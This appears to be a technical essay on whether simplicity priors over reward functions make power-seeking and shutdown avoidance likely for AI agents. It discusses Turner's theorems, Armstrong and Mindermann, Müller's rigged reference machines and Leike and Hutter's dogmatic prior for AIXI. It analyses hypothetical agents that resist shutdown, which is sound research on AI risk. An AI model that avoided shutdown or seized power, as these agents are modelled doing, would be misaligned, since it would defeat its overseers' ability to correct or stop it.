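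The difficulty remains in later counting results. In one small environment, the earlier theorems guaranteed that at least half of every orbit favours avoiding a terminal state, and Turner and Tadepalli raised that fraction to three-quarters. They also suggest that, under average reward, perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. These figures weight every member of an orbit equally. Under a simplicity prior, one reward function that is 20 bits shorter than each of a million others outweighs all of them together, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

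Turner avoided claiming a majority for essentially this reason, since some universal machines may make the reward functions in Alt particularly short. Turner added that if the bound were close to tight, the relabelled version of the prior would favour power-seeking with extremely high probability, but that is a claim about a different prior.

### Power-seeking goals and aligned goals

Shah drew a more modest lesson from the result when summarising it for a newsletter on AI alignment. Suppose an agent is choosing between a shop that sells books and video games and a supermarket that sells food, plants and cleaning supplies. For every goal that makes the shop the better choice, some relabelled goal makes the supermarket better. But if we know that the agent likes books and cares little about food, it doesn't matter that a food-loving counterpart exists. Shah argued that simplicity cannot replace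 such knowledge, because a only slightly longer program can compute the counterpart by searching for the relabelling and applying it. The correction affects this argument too, because the extra length has to include the description of the shops.

One commenter tried to use the bound for a different comparison, between power-seeking goals and aligned ones. Goals that are aligned with what people want are probably complicated, and so are goals that at least match the objective the designers used in training. Suppose the simplest goal of all is at least 20 bits shorter than the simplest aligned goal. If relabelling adds 15 bits, the simplest power-seeking goal must be at least 5 bits shorter than the simplest aligned goal, and power-seeking would be the more likely result.

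Turner found the conclusion plausible but was not sure the sketch worked, and noted that the simplest reward function is probably the one that gives every state the same reward. Every action is optimal under that function, and relabelling doesn't change it, so relabelling can't turn it into a power-seeking goal. The commenter agreed that the comparison should start from the simplest goal that favours one of the two actions.

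Another weakness of the argument is that the two sets overlap, because an aligned goal can itself favour avoiding shutdown. The lengths of the simplest goals in each set also do not determine which set has more total weight. The commenter expected the 15 extra bits to be few compared with the complexity of aligned goals in "messy, complex training environments", but after Turner's correction, a messy environment can increase both numbers. The argument still works if aligned goals are more complex than the simplest relevant goal by more than the number of bits φ adds, but one would have to show this for a particular environment and machine. On another machine, each of these two differences in length could change by up to twice the compiler constant.

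In 2021 Turner called the result reasonable formal evidence that the simplicity prior has malign incentives, but also called it slight evidence in the same discussion. By May 2023 Turner considered the whole argument correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment. Turner objected to the model because reward functions are not goals, the policies of real systems are not optimal, and reward in training usually determines how the learning algorithm updates a network. By 2024 Turner no longer endorsed the post that contained the theorem. Turner still considered its technical explanations correct but thought its speculation wrong, including the suggestion that symmetry might explain why deceptive AI systems are prevalent, since nobody has shown that they are.

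In the essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner blames thousands of hours misdirected to proving power-seeking theorems on the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. The inequality remains a true statement about optimal policies and a prior over computable reward functions, but Turner no longer applies it to trained systems.

### Simple explanations of human behaviour

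In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) used the same style of argument on a different problem, whether an observer could work out what people want from what they do. People make systematic mistakes, so the observer has to infer both a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy and includes the person's biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a person if applying the planner to the reward function produces that person's policy.

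Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly. Any reward function is still compatible with the policy, because some planner ignores the reward function and outputs that policy regardless. Their main result is that preferring pairs of planner and reward function with short descriptions, a natural remedy, does not help much.

Suppose someone always picks chocolate over candy. They might want nothing and pick chocolate anyway. They might want, at each moment, to do exactly what they do, and greedily do it. Or they might dislike exactly those actions and always choose what they dislike most. Each explanation pairs a planner with a reward function, and Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. The degenerate pairs are also simple. In the shortest pair compatible with the person's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function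 yields the person's policy. A few short operations on that policy yield each degenerate pair, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest compatible pair.

The true explanation of a person's behaviour also has a counterpart in which the reward function has the opposite sign and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel, so both explanations give the same behaviour, and they are nearly equal in length.

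"Much longer" and "nearly equal" depend on the language, so Armstrong and Mindermann define a class of reasonable languages. A language is reasonable if the operations above never lengthen the description of a pair by more than *d* bits, for some *d* that seems intuitively low enough. In support, they note that finding the best available action takes little more than a loop, a comparison and a stored value in most standard languages. They acknowledge that the claim is false in some languages, such as one that writes the true pair as a single 0 and gives every other pair an extremely long program. They call the question of what makes a language reasonable "a long-standing open problem".

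The definition nearly assumes the conclusion, because the proof relies mostly on the operations having low complexity. Turner's theorem includes a similar complexity in its O(1) term but does not specify its size, so the theorem covers every universal machine without giving a definite number. Armstrong and Mindermann get a definite number by excluding the machines on which it would be large.

They also make a stronger conjecture, that the explanations people would accept are more complex than the degenerate ones, and give qualitative arguments for it. An acceptable explanation would have to quantify biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and account for that effect being stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. These are good reasons to expect acceptable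 explanations to have long descriptions in ordinary languages. If the conjecture is right, a simplicity prior favours degenerate explanations. They prove only that the prior cannot penalise degenerate explanations by more than a factor of 2^*d* relative to the simplest compatible pair.

That factor could be large. If *d* were 15, the prior could make the simplest pair 32,768 times as probable as a degenerate one. Evidence about the person's behaviour would never change these relative odds, because all compatible pairs predict the same policy.

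### From a few extra bits to a majority

Turner's result and that of Armstrong and Mindermann both have the form "for every object of one kind there is an object of another kind that is not much more complex". Statements of this form still hold, with a larger constant, when the reference machine changes. Suppose the relabelled function φR is at most C bits longer than R on machine U, and description lengths on machine V differ from those on U by at most c bits. The lengths of R and φR can each change by up to c bits, so φR is at most C + 2c bits longer than R on V.

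A majority is harder to guarantee because it requires the odds P_U(Seek)/P_U(Alt) to exceed 1. Turner's method guarantees only that the odds are at least 2^(−C), where C is the non-negative program length, in bits, that a relabelling adds. Even if the relabelling and the connecting code added no length, the method would guarantee only even odds.

The reasoning also works in the opposite direction, so it is a poor guide to which kind of goal has more weight. Because φ swaps states in pairs, applying it twice restores R, so R is also at most C bits longer than φR. On the grid, any goal with a single best cell other than the off switch becomes a goal that favours shutdown when that cell is exchanged with the switch. There are 15 such exchanges. If none of them adds more than C bits to a goal's length, the goals that favour shutdown have at least 2^(−C)/15 of the weight of the goals they came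 from. This could be called a proof that a simplicity prior assigns non-negligible probability to goals that favour shutdown, with a bound about four bits looser than the original. Both bounds hold in language A, where goals that avoid shutdown have more weight, and in language B, where they have less.

No bound of this type could exclude such reversals on universal machines. A short proof in *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior* shows that choosing the right universal machine can bring the probability of a fixed set of goals as close to 1 or 0 as one likes, provided the set contains some but not all of the possible goals. Turner's inequality remains true on a machine that favours Alt in this way. Such a machine has short programs for a few chosen reward functions and long ones for almost everything else, and any program that begins with the connecting code is long. C therefore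 rises with the bias, and the share of power-seeking goals that the inequality guarantees shrinks towards zero.

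## Reference machines built to reverse a conclusion

Every computable reward function has more than half of the prior on some universal machine. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives the construction for a string s of a million coin flips. On an ordinary universal machine U, s almost certainly has no short program, so its probability is about 2^(−1,000,000). Müller then defines a second machine V, which prints s on input 0 and, on any input that begins with 1, removes the 1 and runs the rest on U. V is universal because it can do whatever U does, given one extra bit of input. But when its input bits are chosen by coin flips, V prints s more than half the time.

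If s is replaced with R_off, the reward function that gives 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else, then R_off has a one-bit program on V and a weight of 1/2 before normalising. The program for every other reward function is one bit longer on V than on U, which halves that function's weight. Those weights summed to less than 1 on U, so they sum to less than 1/2 on V, and R_off has more than half of the prior after normalising. Making this change to language A gives language B for the 16-cell grid.

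A longer prefix gives R_off a larger majority. If V runs a program on U only after reading ten 1s, all the other reward functions together weigh at most 1/1,024, so R_off has at least 512/513 (99.8%) of the prior. The same construction works equally well in favour of power-seeking. If V instead prints "1 for every state except shutdown" on input 0, as language C does, avoiding shutdown is optimal for more than half of the prior, whatever the odds on U.

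Therefore, in any environment where some computable reward function makes shutdown strictly optimal, the claim that most of the simplicity prior favours power-seeking cannot hold on every universal machine. This matters because machine-independence is the usual standard in the field. *Realism about the external world* (2026), which builds a theory on such priors, notes that the theorems of algorithmic information theory hold for any choice of universal machine, and it counts as predictions only those that do not depend on the machine. Turner's inequality meets this standard, unlike a majority claim.

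The obvious objection is that V is rigged. Müller agrees that the altered machine seems quite unnatural, but points out that the theory has no obvious way to distinguish it from a better one. The objection also assumes what *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls "simplicity realism", the view that simplicity is an objective property that different languages all track imperfectly. The paper suggests that discussions in computer science often take this view for granted. It contrasts this with "trivial simplicity", where calling a hypothesis simple just means that it has a high prior probability. On V, the goal of being off may be simple only in the trivial sense.

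Müller suggests that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. V needs one bit to imitate U, while U needs all million bits of s to imitate V. Müller hoped to turn this into a natural weighting of all universal machines, but proved that the attempt fails. The asymmetry is enormous for a random string, but it almost disappears for a simple goal. If R_off takes 20 bits on U, then U can imitate V with those 20 bits and some code that checks the first symbol of the input. The simpler a goal already is, the less a machine has to change to give that goal a majority, so the length of the interpreter gives little sign that anything is wrong with V.

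### How far the odds can move

Let c be the number of extra bits that U needs to imitate V, and c′ the number that V needs to imitate U. For every reward function R,

K_U(R) ≤ K_V(R) + c and K_V(R) ≤ K_U(R) + c′.

Write W_U(A) for the sum of 2^(−K_U(R)) over the reward functions in A, before normalising. As before, A contains the reward functions that strictly favour the power-seeking action and B those that strictly favour its alternative. By the second inequality, moving from U to V can divide the weight of A by at most 2^(c′). By the first, it can multiply the weight of B by at most 2^c. Dividing one by the other gives

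W_V(A)/W_V(B) ≥ 2^(−(c + c′)) × W_U(A)/W_U(B).

The normalising sums cancel, and exchanging A and B gives the matching upper bound. The odds can therefore change by a factor of at most 2^(c + c′). The earlier bound of 2^(2c) used the length of the longer interpreter for both directions. The new bound is tighter when one direction needs a much shorter interpreter than the other, as with Müller's machine.

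Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, derive a similar limit for priors over environments. They use one constant c for translation between the machines in both directions and show that changing the machine multiplies any environment's normalised probability by at most 4^c. One factor of 2^c comes from the environment's weight and the other from the normalising sum.

A majority on U is certain to survive on V only if the odds on U exceed 2^(c + c′). Odds of 99 to 1 are safe if c + c′ is below 6.6 bits, and odds of a million to one are safe if it is below about 20 bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary text. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) says the constant is small for reasonable machines, but whether it is small enough here depends on the odds. Two interpreters of 100 bits each, which are short by Kolmogorov's standard, allow the odds to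 change by a factor of up to 2^200, or about 10^60.

The grid shows that the limit is exact. Languages A and B are too weak to run interpreters, but the largest differences in description length can replace c and c′. The goal of being off is 4 bits longer in A than in B, and every other goal is 1 bit longer in B than in A, so c + c′ = 5. Odds of 27 to 1 are guaranteed not to reverse only if this sum is below log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. Switching from A to B changes the odds by the full factor of 2^5, because it lengthens every goal that favours avoidance and shortens the only goal that favours shutdown.

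The same calculation shows why Müller's alteration is always enough to reverse the conclusion. Suppose R_off takes k bits on U. The alteration multiplies its weight by 2^(k−1) and halves every other weight, so R_off gains a factor of 2^k on each of its rivals. The odds against shutdown on U must have been less than 2^k to one, because R_off alone weighs 2^(−k) and, by Kraft's inequality, everything else weighs at most 1 − 2^(−k) in total. For odds of a million to one in favour of avoidance, every goal that strictly favours shutdown would have to take at least 20 bits. That is a strong requirement for a goal that an engineer could state in a few words, though it could be met on a machine where all programs are long.

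### Larger environments

The compiler constant may matter less in larger environments, just as it matters less for longer strings. Turner and Tadepalli's ratios grow with the number of outcomes the agent can keep available, so the odds might exceed any fixed 2^(c + c′) in an environment with enough such outcomes.

A goal with a fixed short program keeps its weight however many other goals there are. Suppose an agent can stay forever in any of N numbered states, one of which is shutdown, and each goal rewards exactly one state. A goal's program is the number of its state, written in binary and preceded by one zero for each digit after the first, so 1 becomes 1, 2 becomes 010 and 5 becomes 00101. This is a standard code for whole numbers, and no codeword is the beginning of another. The goal for state 1 has weight 1/2, the goals for states 2 and 3 have a combined weight of 1/4, those for states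 4 to 7 have a combined weight of 1/8, and so on.

The table gives the odds that avoiding shutdown is optimal, first with equal weights for all goals and then with this code.

| Number of states | Equal weights | Shutdown is state 5 | Shutdown is state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 1,023 | 1,022 to 1 | 30.97 to 1 | 0.998 to 1 |
| 1,048,575 | 1,048,574 to 1 | just under 31 to 1 | just under 1 to 1 |

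With equal weights, the odds grow with the number of states. Under the code they approach a ceiling, because each new block of states has twice as many members as the previous one but half the total weight. If shutdown is state 5, its goal has weight 1/32, so the odds cannot exceed 31 to 1 however many states the environment has. Odds of 31 to 1 protect the majority only against a change of machine with c + c′ below 5 bits.

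On a universal machine, the description of R_off can get longer as the environment grows. A reward function on N states is a list of N numbers, so a program that prints the list must determine N, which can take about log₂ N bits or more. But every other reward function on those states is also a list of length N, so its program must determine N too. The shared bits cancel in the odds, to within a fixed factor, and R_off keeps at least a fixed share of the prior.

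Larger environments do help the claim that simple goals favour power-seeking if the description of shutdown gets longer relative to the rest. This happens in language A, which treats every cell alike, so shutdown's share shrinks as the grid grows. A universal machine rarely treats states so evenly, because it has short programs for "the first state", "the last state" and "the state where the power flag is 0", whatever the size of the environment. Shutdown would have to be one arbitrary configuration among very many, with no such short description, but an off switch that sets a single named variable does have one.

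### An ideal agent with a bad prior

The most thorough study of altered reference machines, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), examines their direct effect on the actions of AIXI. AIXI is a theoretical agent whose prior covers all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards between 0 and 1. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward under its prior.

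*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this prior as covering both environments and reward functions, and as motivated by first principles, not arbitrary. Those principles explain why weight should fall with description length, but they don't determine which machine measures that length. AIXI also averages over possible reward rules to choose a single course of action, whereas arguments about simple goals concern which action is optimal for most of the rules by weight.

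Leike and Hutter's first construction, the indifference prior, makes all behaviour equally good for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. If the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, every program on the altered machine begins with a key of m bits. At each step where the key has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the environment. All keys have equal weight because they have the same length. So for every environment that rewards staying on and gives nothing for switching off, another is equally probable with the two actions swapped. Whatever the agent does, the environment receives an effectively random sequence of actions, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward.

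Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs shorter than m bits and has to change whenever the agent's lifetime increases. Their second construction, the dogmatic prior, works for any lifetime. For any computable policy π, any standard simplicity prior ξ and a small threshold ε, there is another universal prior ξ′ under which AIXI's only optimal action is the one π prescribes, as long as AIXI has followed π so far and the expected future reward of π under ξ stays above ε.

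The proof adds one environment, ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν behaves exactly as ξ predicts. Once the agent deviates from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new prior puts a weight of 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on the old mixture ξ. It remains a universal prior because every computable environment still has positive weight.

Obeying π has the same value under ν as under ξ, and by assumption that value is more than ε. Disobeying is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Since ξ has only ε/(1 + ε) of the total weight, disobeying is worth less than ε overall, so the agent obeys. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that the first act of disobedience leads to hell, and it will not disobey unless following π is worth less than 1% of the maximum reward.

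The policy π can be any computable policy, including one that protects the agent from shutdown at all costs and one that never moves. *Universal Intelligence* scores a policy by its expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by their simplicity. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, some universal prior makes this score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and they give "do nothing" as an example. AIXI itself can score close to the minimum if the machine that defines its prior differs from the machine that defines the test. One can also keep AIXI fixed and choose the test's machine so that AIXI scores almost 0 while some other policy scores almost 1.

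AIXI's optimality guarantee still holds in these cases, because it means only that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. Even a dogmatic AIXI that does nothing satisfies it. Pareto optimality is a standard that doesn't depend on a prior. A policy meets it if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy and any rival that acts differently at some point, there is an environment that rewards the policy forever from that point and gives the rival nothing.

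They also give upper limits on how many bits each kind of machine needs to imitate the other. The table adds Müller's machine, and all lengths are measured on the ordinary machine U.

| Altered machine | Bits U needs to imitate it | Bits it needs to imitate U | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller's, for a string s | K(s) + O(1) | 1 | s has over half the probability |
| Indifference prior, lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) + O(1) | m | Every policy is optimal |
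| Dogmatic prior, policy π, threshold ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + O(1) | −log₂ ε, rounded up | AIXI follows π |

For ε = 0.01, the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs 7 bits to imitate U. In the other direction, K(U), the length of an interpreter for U written for U itself, does not depend on the policy, and K(π) is small for a policy as simple as doing nothing. A limit on the compiler constant loose enough to admit pairs of real programming languages could easily admit this machine too. Leike and Hutter consider such a limit and object that it only moves the arbitrary choice to the machine used to measure the others.

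### Why prediction recovers and action may not

A predictor with a simplicity prior also starts with whatever bias its machine has. Suppose that changing the machine makes a false hypothesis 2^200 times more probable relative to the true one. If the true hypothesis gives each observation twice the probability that the false one does, each observation doubles the odds in favour of the truth, and 200 observations cancel the bias. In general, about c bits of evidence cancel a bias of c bits, and a long sequence supplies far more than that, so a change of machine adds only a constant to the bound on a predictor's errors.

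The argument works only if the true hypothesis starts with some weight, a condition known as a grain of truth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) relies on it for agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. Every universal prior satisfies this condition for computable sequences, so all of them eventually predict well.

Li and Teng show that the guarantee is more fragile for real predictors, which only approximate the ideal one. If a predictor is trained under one machine's prior and tested under another's, the bound on its average excess error is of the order of c + 4^c × η, where η measures, in bits, how far the predictor falls short of the ideal one for its training prior. With c = 10 and η = 0.001, the second term is about 1,049, about a hundred times the first. In the worst case, the error in a single environment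 can grow in proportion to η × 2^K, where K is the environment's description length. Even in prediction, then, the constant is harmless only if the approximation is very good or the two machines are very close.

The dogmatic prior prevents this correction even for an ideal reasoner. As long as the agent obeys π, the environment ν and the mixture ξ give every observation the same probability. No observation can shift the balance between them, so the agent remains 99% sure of hell after a million steps of obedience. It could test this belief only by disobeying, which the prior deters. AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, as Leike and Hutter note, but it does not learn the value of actions it never takes.

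In one example, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than random guessing. The problem disappears if the agent cares only about the next reward, because the threat of future punishment no longer deters it from leaving that policy. A biased prior does lasting damage when an action has consequences that the agent cares about but has never observed.

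Another exception applies to priors that cover only ergodic MDPs, in which an agent can always return to any state it has left. If the agent's effective horizon also grows without limit, its behaviour approaches the optimum from any such prior, because no mistake is permanent. An environment with a terminal shutdown state is not ergodic, so the exception does not cover shutdown, the action that the power-seeking argument is about.

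Deliberate exploration is a partial remedy. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, whose average performance converges to the optimum whatever reference machine it uses. To achieve this, it has to take exploratory actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where its actions no longer make any difference. An agent that explores by shutting itself down would be in such a trap and would learn nothing more about the alternatives.

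### Data about goals

The claim that most simple goals favour power-seeking describes an average over the prior before any observations, so as it stands no evidence can correct the choice of machine. Observations could outweigh the constant difference between machines only if different goals predicted them with different probabilities.

An agent's behaviour can sometimes settle the conclusion regardless of which language is used. Suppose the robot on the 16-cell grid walks to cell (2,3) and stays there, although it could have reached the off switch. If the robot is optimal, only three of the 24 goals in language A remain possible: cell (2,3), row 2 and column 3. None of them favours shutdown, and the same three goals remain in language B. The conclusion is therefore the same in both languages, but the prior contributes little to it, because the robot has already shown that it avoids the switch.

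The case is harder when the robot has never been able to reach the off switch, for example because a wall surrounds it during the observations. Suppose one goal gives a reward of 1 for cell (2,3) and 0 for everything else, and a second goal is the same except that it gives a reward of 2 for the off switch. While the wall stands, the robot goes to (2,3) under either goal, so every record of its behaviour has the same probability under both. Once the wall is removed, the first goal favours staying on and the second favours shutdown. The observations leave the odds between the two goals unchanged, and a different reference machine can shift those odds by a factor of up to 2^(c + c′).

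This works like the dogmatic prior, in that two hypotheses agree on everything seen so far but disagree about the action in question. Rewards supplied in training leave the same gap because they don't cover states that never came up. If the observer also cannot assume that the agent is optimal, every reward function is compatible with the agent's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add normative assumptions, which observation cannot provide.

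A sample of goals would be a different kind of evidence. If one training process produced thousands of agents, and someone could write down each agent's goal, the sample would show which goals that process tends to produce. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) models this kind of learning, though for sequences of symbols rather than goals. It replaces the single reference machine with a second prior, or hyperprior, over all universal machines. Each sequence in a data set raises the relative weight of the machines that gave it a high probability. Young shows that the result is always equivalent to the prior of some universal machine, so the data in effect determine which reference machine is used.

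The total extra error, compared with a predictor that knows the true source, is at most log2(1/w) bits, where w is the weight the hyperprior gives that source. For a source of goals with a weight of 2^(−200), the extra error would total at most 200 bits, or an average of 0.02 bits per goal over a sample of 10,000 goals. The hyperprior is itself an arbitrary choice, as Young acknowledges, but its influence shrinks as the sample grows.

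A sample like that would make the simplicity prior almost redundant for the question of shutdown. Counting how many of the 10,000 goals favour avoiding shutdown would estimate the proportion to within about one percentage point, without using description length. But the sample would be hard to obtain, because each entry would have to include the reward that the agent assigns to being off, and behaviour doesn't determine that reward for agents that have never had access to an off switch.

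## Relabelling the states: what holds for most encodings

A claim that fails under some encodings may still hold under most of them. The orbit theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that, in any situation that meets its conditions, most relabelled versions of a simplicity prior favour the power-seeking action.

Relabelling the states of a simplicity prior is the same operation as changing the encoding. A program works with the names of states, not with the states themselves. Let e be an encoding that gives each state s a name e(s), and let r be the function from names to numbers that some program computes. Under e, that program describes the reward function R(s) = r(e(s)). Now let φ be a relabelling, and let a second encoding e′ give each state s the name that φ(s) used to have, so that e′(s) = e(φ(s)). The same program now describes

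R′(s) = r(e(φ(s))) = R(φ(s)),

which is R with its rewards moved among the states. The program is as long as before, so R′ has the same weight under e′ as R had under e. The same goes for every other program, so the prior under e′ is the old prior with its states relabelled.

Conversely, if two encodings use the same set of names, some relabelling of the states turns one into the other. The orbit of a simplicity prior is therefore the set of priors we get by keeping the machine fixed and assigning those names to states in every possible way. For a simplicity prior, the orbit theorem means that most of these encodings favour power-seeking, where "most" means at least half, leaving ties aside.

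A change of encoding can also be treated as a change of reference machine. Instead of renaming the states, one can add a final step to the machine U that applies φ to every reward function it outputs. The old and new machines can simulate each other with about K_U(φ) extra bits, so the limits on how much a change of machine can alter the odds also apply to changes of encoding.

### Counting encodings in two examples

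In the candy example, suppose the three outcomes are named 1, 2 and 3, and the prior gives the goals of reaching them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The 3 to 1 ratio between the last two weights can arise if the prior counts every program for a goal, not just the shortest. There are six ways to assign the names.

| Weight of candy | Weight of chocolate | Weight of hug | Probability that waiting is optimal |
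|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Waiting has a majority under four of the six encodings. Candy has the majority under the other two, which give it the name with the most weight. No other choice of weights could give candy a majority more often, because at most one name can have more than half the weight, and candy has that name in only two of the six encodings. The average of the last column is 2/3, the same as under a uniform prior, and would be 2/3 for any weights.

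On the 16-cell grid, a larger share of encodings favours avoiding shutdown than the theorem guarantees. Language A gives every cell a 5-bit program and places every cell in one row and one column, so the odds are 27 to 1 in favour of avoiding shutdown however the cells are named. Language B has a one-bit program that rewards the cell named (0,0). If the off switch has any other name, that program favours avoiding shutdown, which then has 58/63 of the weight against 1/63 for shutdown. One encoding in 16 names the switch (0,0), and the odds are then 32 to 27 in favour of shutdown.

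Two claims can each hold for most encodings without both holding for most encodings. Turner and colleagues point this out for an environment with a shutdown state and two rooms. Most relabelled distributions give a state in the left room more POWER than shutdown, and most give a state in the right room more than the one in the left, but the two majorities may consist of different distributions. If each claim holds for 60% of encodings, both may hold for as few as 20%.

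### Müller's search for a natural machine

Counting every encoding equally is one way to avoid choosing between them. Müller hoped to find a better weighting, based on how easily computers imitate one another, by using a random walk among universal computers. After a computer reads one bit of input, it treats the rest as some computer would, possibly a different one, so reading a bit can be a step from one computer to another. The walk takes only steps that lead to universal computers, and picks either bit with equal probability when both do.

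If the share of time the walk spent at each computer settled to a fixed value, that share would be a natural weight for the computer. Müller's rigged machine would have a tiny weight, because the walk would hardly ever reach it. These weights would form a stationary distribution, meaning one more step of the walk would leave them unchanged.

Müller proved that the set of all universal computers has no stationary distribution. The proof builds an endless chain of these computers, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, in which Mᵢ reads i bits. If all the bits are zero, Mᵢ becomes an ordinary universal computer, and otherwise it becomes Mᵢ₊₁. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at M₁ and halves at each later step, so a random walk starting at M₁ has a probability of about 0.29 of staying on the chain for ever. Every universal computer can reach M₁, so the walk drifts away from any given computer and in the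 long run spends no fixed share of its time there. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each member mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

A second proof relabels the outputs by applying any computable permutation of the possible output strings to the output of every computer. If one computer could become another by reading a certain bit, their altered versions are related in the same way, so the walk has the same structure as before. A stationary distribution would therefore have to give a string the same probability as every string that such a permutation can turn it into. There are infinitely many of those, and infinitely many equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1.

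Some restricted sets of computers do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every computer in the set resets to one chosen universal machine whenever a particular word appears in its input, which keeps the walk from drifting away. But the distribution depends on the chosen word and machine. Applying a computable permutation to the outputs of the whole set gives another set that has its own stationary distribution and attaches the same numerical weights to different strings. The second set is as good as the first by Müller's criterion, so no set is uniquely natural.

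Müller interprets the leftover ambiguity as the freedom to rename the objects that the strings describe. Suppose a physicist wants to measure the complexity of the exact state of a box of gas, with positions and velocities rounded to fit in a finite string. The string could list the positions or the velocities first, and could store the numbers in various formats. If two encodings are both one-to-one and computable, a computable permutation turns one into the other, but the same state can have a different complexity under each. Müller concludes that any attempt to remove the additive constants from description length will run into this ambiguity, and expects all such attempts to fail.

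That last step is an argument rather than a theorem, and it applies only to methods that treat all computable permutations alike. It doesn't apply to a method that favours some ways of describing a gas from the outset, but anyone using such a method has to justify that preference.

For a finite set of states, the contradiction in the second proof disappears, because finitely many equal probabilities can add up to 1. Averaging the prior over all encodings gives every member of an orbit the same weight (1/3 for each outcome in the candy example), so the result is a symmetric distribution in Tarsney's sense. A finite MDP therefore has a version of the simplicity prior that doesn't depend on the choice of encoding, but this version no longer favours a goal over its relabelled counterparts for being simpler.

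### From most encodings to the one in use

Anyone who applies a simplicity prior has to use a particular encoding. A result that holds for most encodings supports a conclusion about that one only to the extent that it is typical, and there is reason to doubt that it is. Sixteen states have 16! relabellings, about 21 trillion or 2^44. Because no valid program is the beginning of another, at most 2^33 programs have 33 bits or fewer, so fewer than one relabelling in 2,400 can have a description that short. Almost all the others are close to arbitrary lists of which name goes with which cell.

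On the grid, a typical encoding gives neighbouring cells unrelated coordinates, so the cells labelled "row 2" are scattered over the map. Nobody would design a robot's memory this way, but the orbit theorem counts each encoding equally, and nearly all encodings are of this sort. The few with short descriptions could all favour shutdown without changing the majority result, and the theorem does not determine whether they do.

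In language B, orderly encodings favour shutdown more often than encodings in general. A square map has eight orientations, counting rotations and reflections, and two of them name the off switch's corner (0,0). A quarter of the orderly encodings therefore favour shutdown, compared with a sixteenth of all encodings. The proportion is higher still if the short name comes from a status flag. An engineer who adds such a flag deliberately attaches it to the switch, however the map is oriented, and every encoding that gives the switch the short name favours shutdown.

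The orderly encodings can also favour power-seeking more than the typical one does. Language C has a one-bit program that rewards every cell except the one named (0,0). If that cell is the switch, the odds of avoidance against shutdown are 59 to 1. If the switch has any other name, the program rewards the switch and 14 other cells, which leaves the robot indifferent, and the odds fall to 27 to 1. In both languages, the difference arises because people choose names with the switch in mind.

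Even when a large majority of encodings give the same result, a small change of encoding can change the result. Starting from an encoding in which language B favours avoidance, swapping two names reverses the result, and the swap takes only 8 bits to specify.

### Thorstad's objection to counting within orbits

Thorstad makes a related objection about agents instead of encodings, using the environment with a shutdown state and two rooms. An agent assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of two states in the left room, 1 to each of two states in the right room, and 0 to everything else, so it prefers to shut down. Swapping the values of shutdown and a state in the right room produces an agent that goes right, and swapping the values of shutdown and a state in the left room produces one that goes left. Most relabelled versions of the agent avoid shutdown. But an agent acts on the values it has, so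 facts about its relabelled versions are, in Thorstad's term, motivationally inert and do not directly predict what it will do.

Thorstad denies that the count shows how easily the agent could have turned out otherwise, although he considers this the most natural way to read it. On that reading, an agent that wants to shut down would be lucky, because slightly different training could have given it one of the many relabelled sets of values. But suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The relabelled person, who values robbery at 1 and help at −100, is not someone they could easily have become. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values, and a crime ranks highest in 18 of them, but this does not make the person any more likely to have become a criminal.

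The objection carries over to encodings. The relabelled versions of a prior are relevant if we could easily have been using them, or if we don't know which of them is right, but we can't establish either just by counting them. Thorstad's example favours the objection, however, because people learn their values from an upbringing that discourages robbery. The corresponding claim about AI systems is that training will steer them away from harmful values just as reliably. Thorstad defends this claim by appealing to AI systems' capacity for moral learning, which is a separate issue from how to count reward functions.

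Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how finely a model divides the outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it can move freely between harmless activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Either designers can remove the danger by adding a Dreamland, or agents would value all its states about equally, in which case counting states was already a poor guide.

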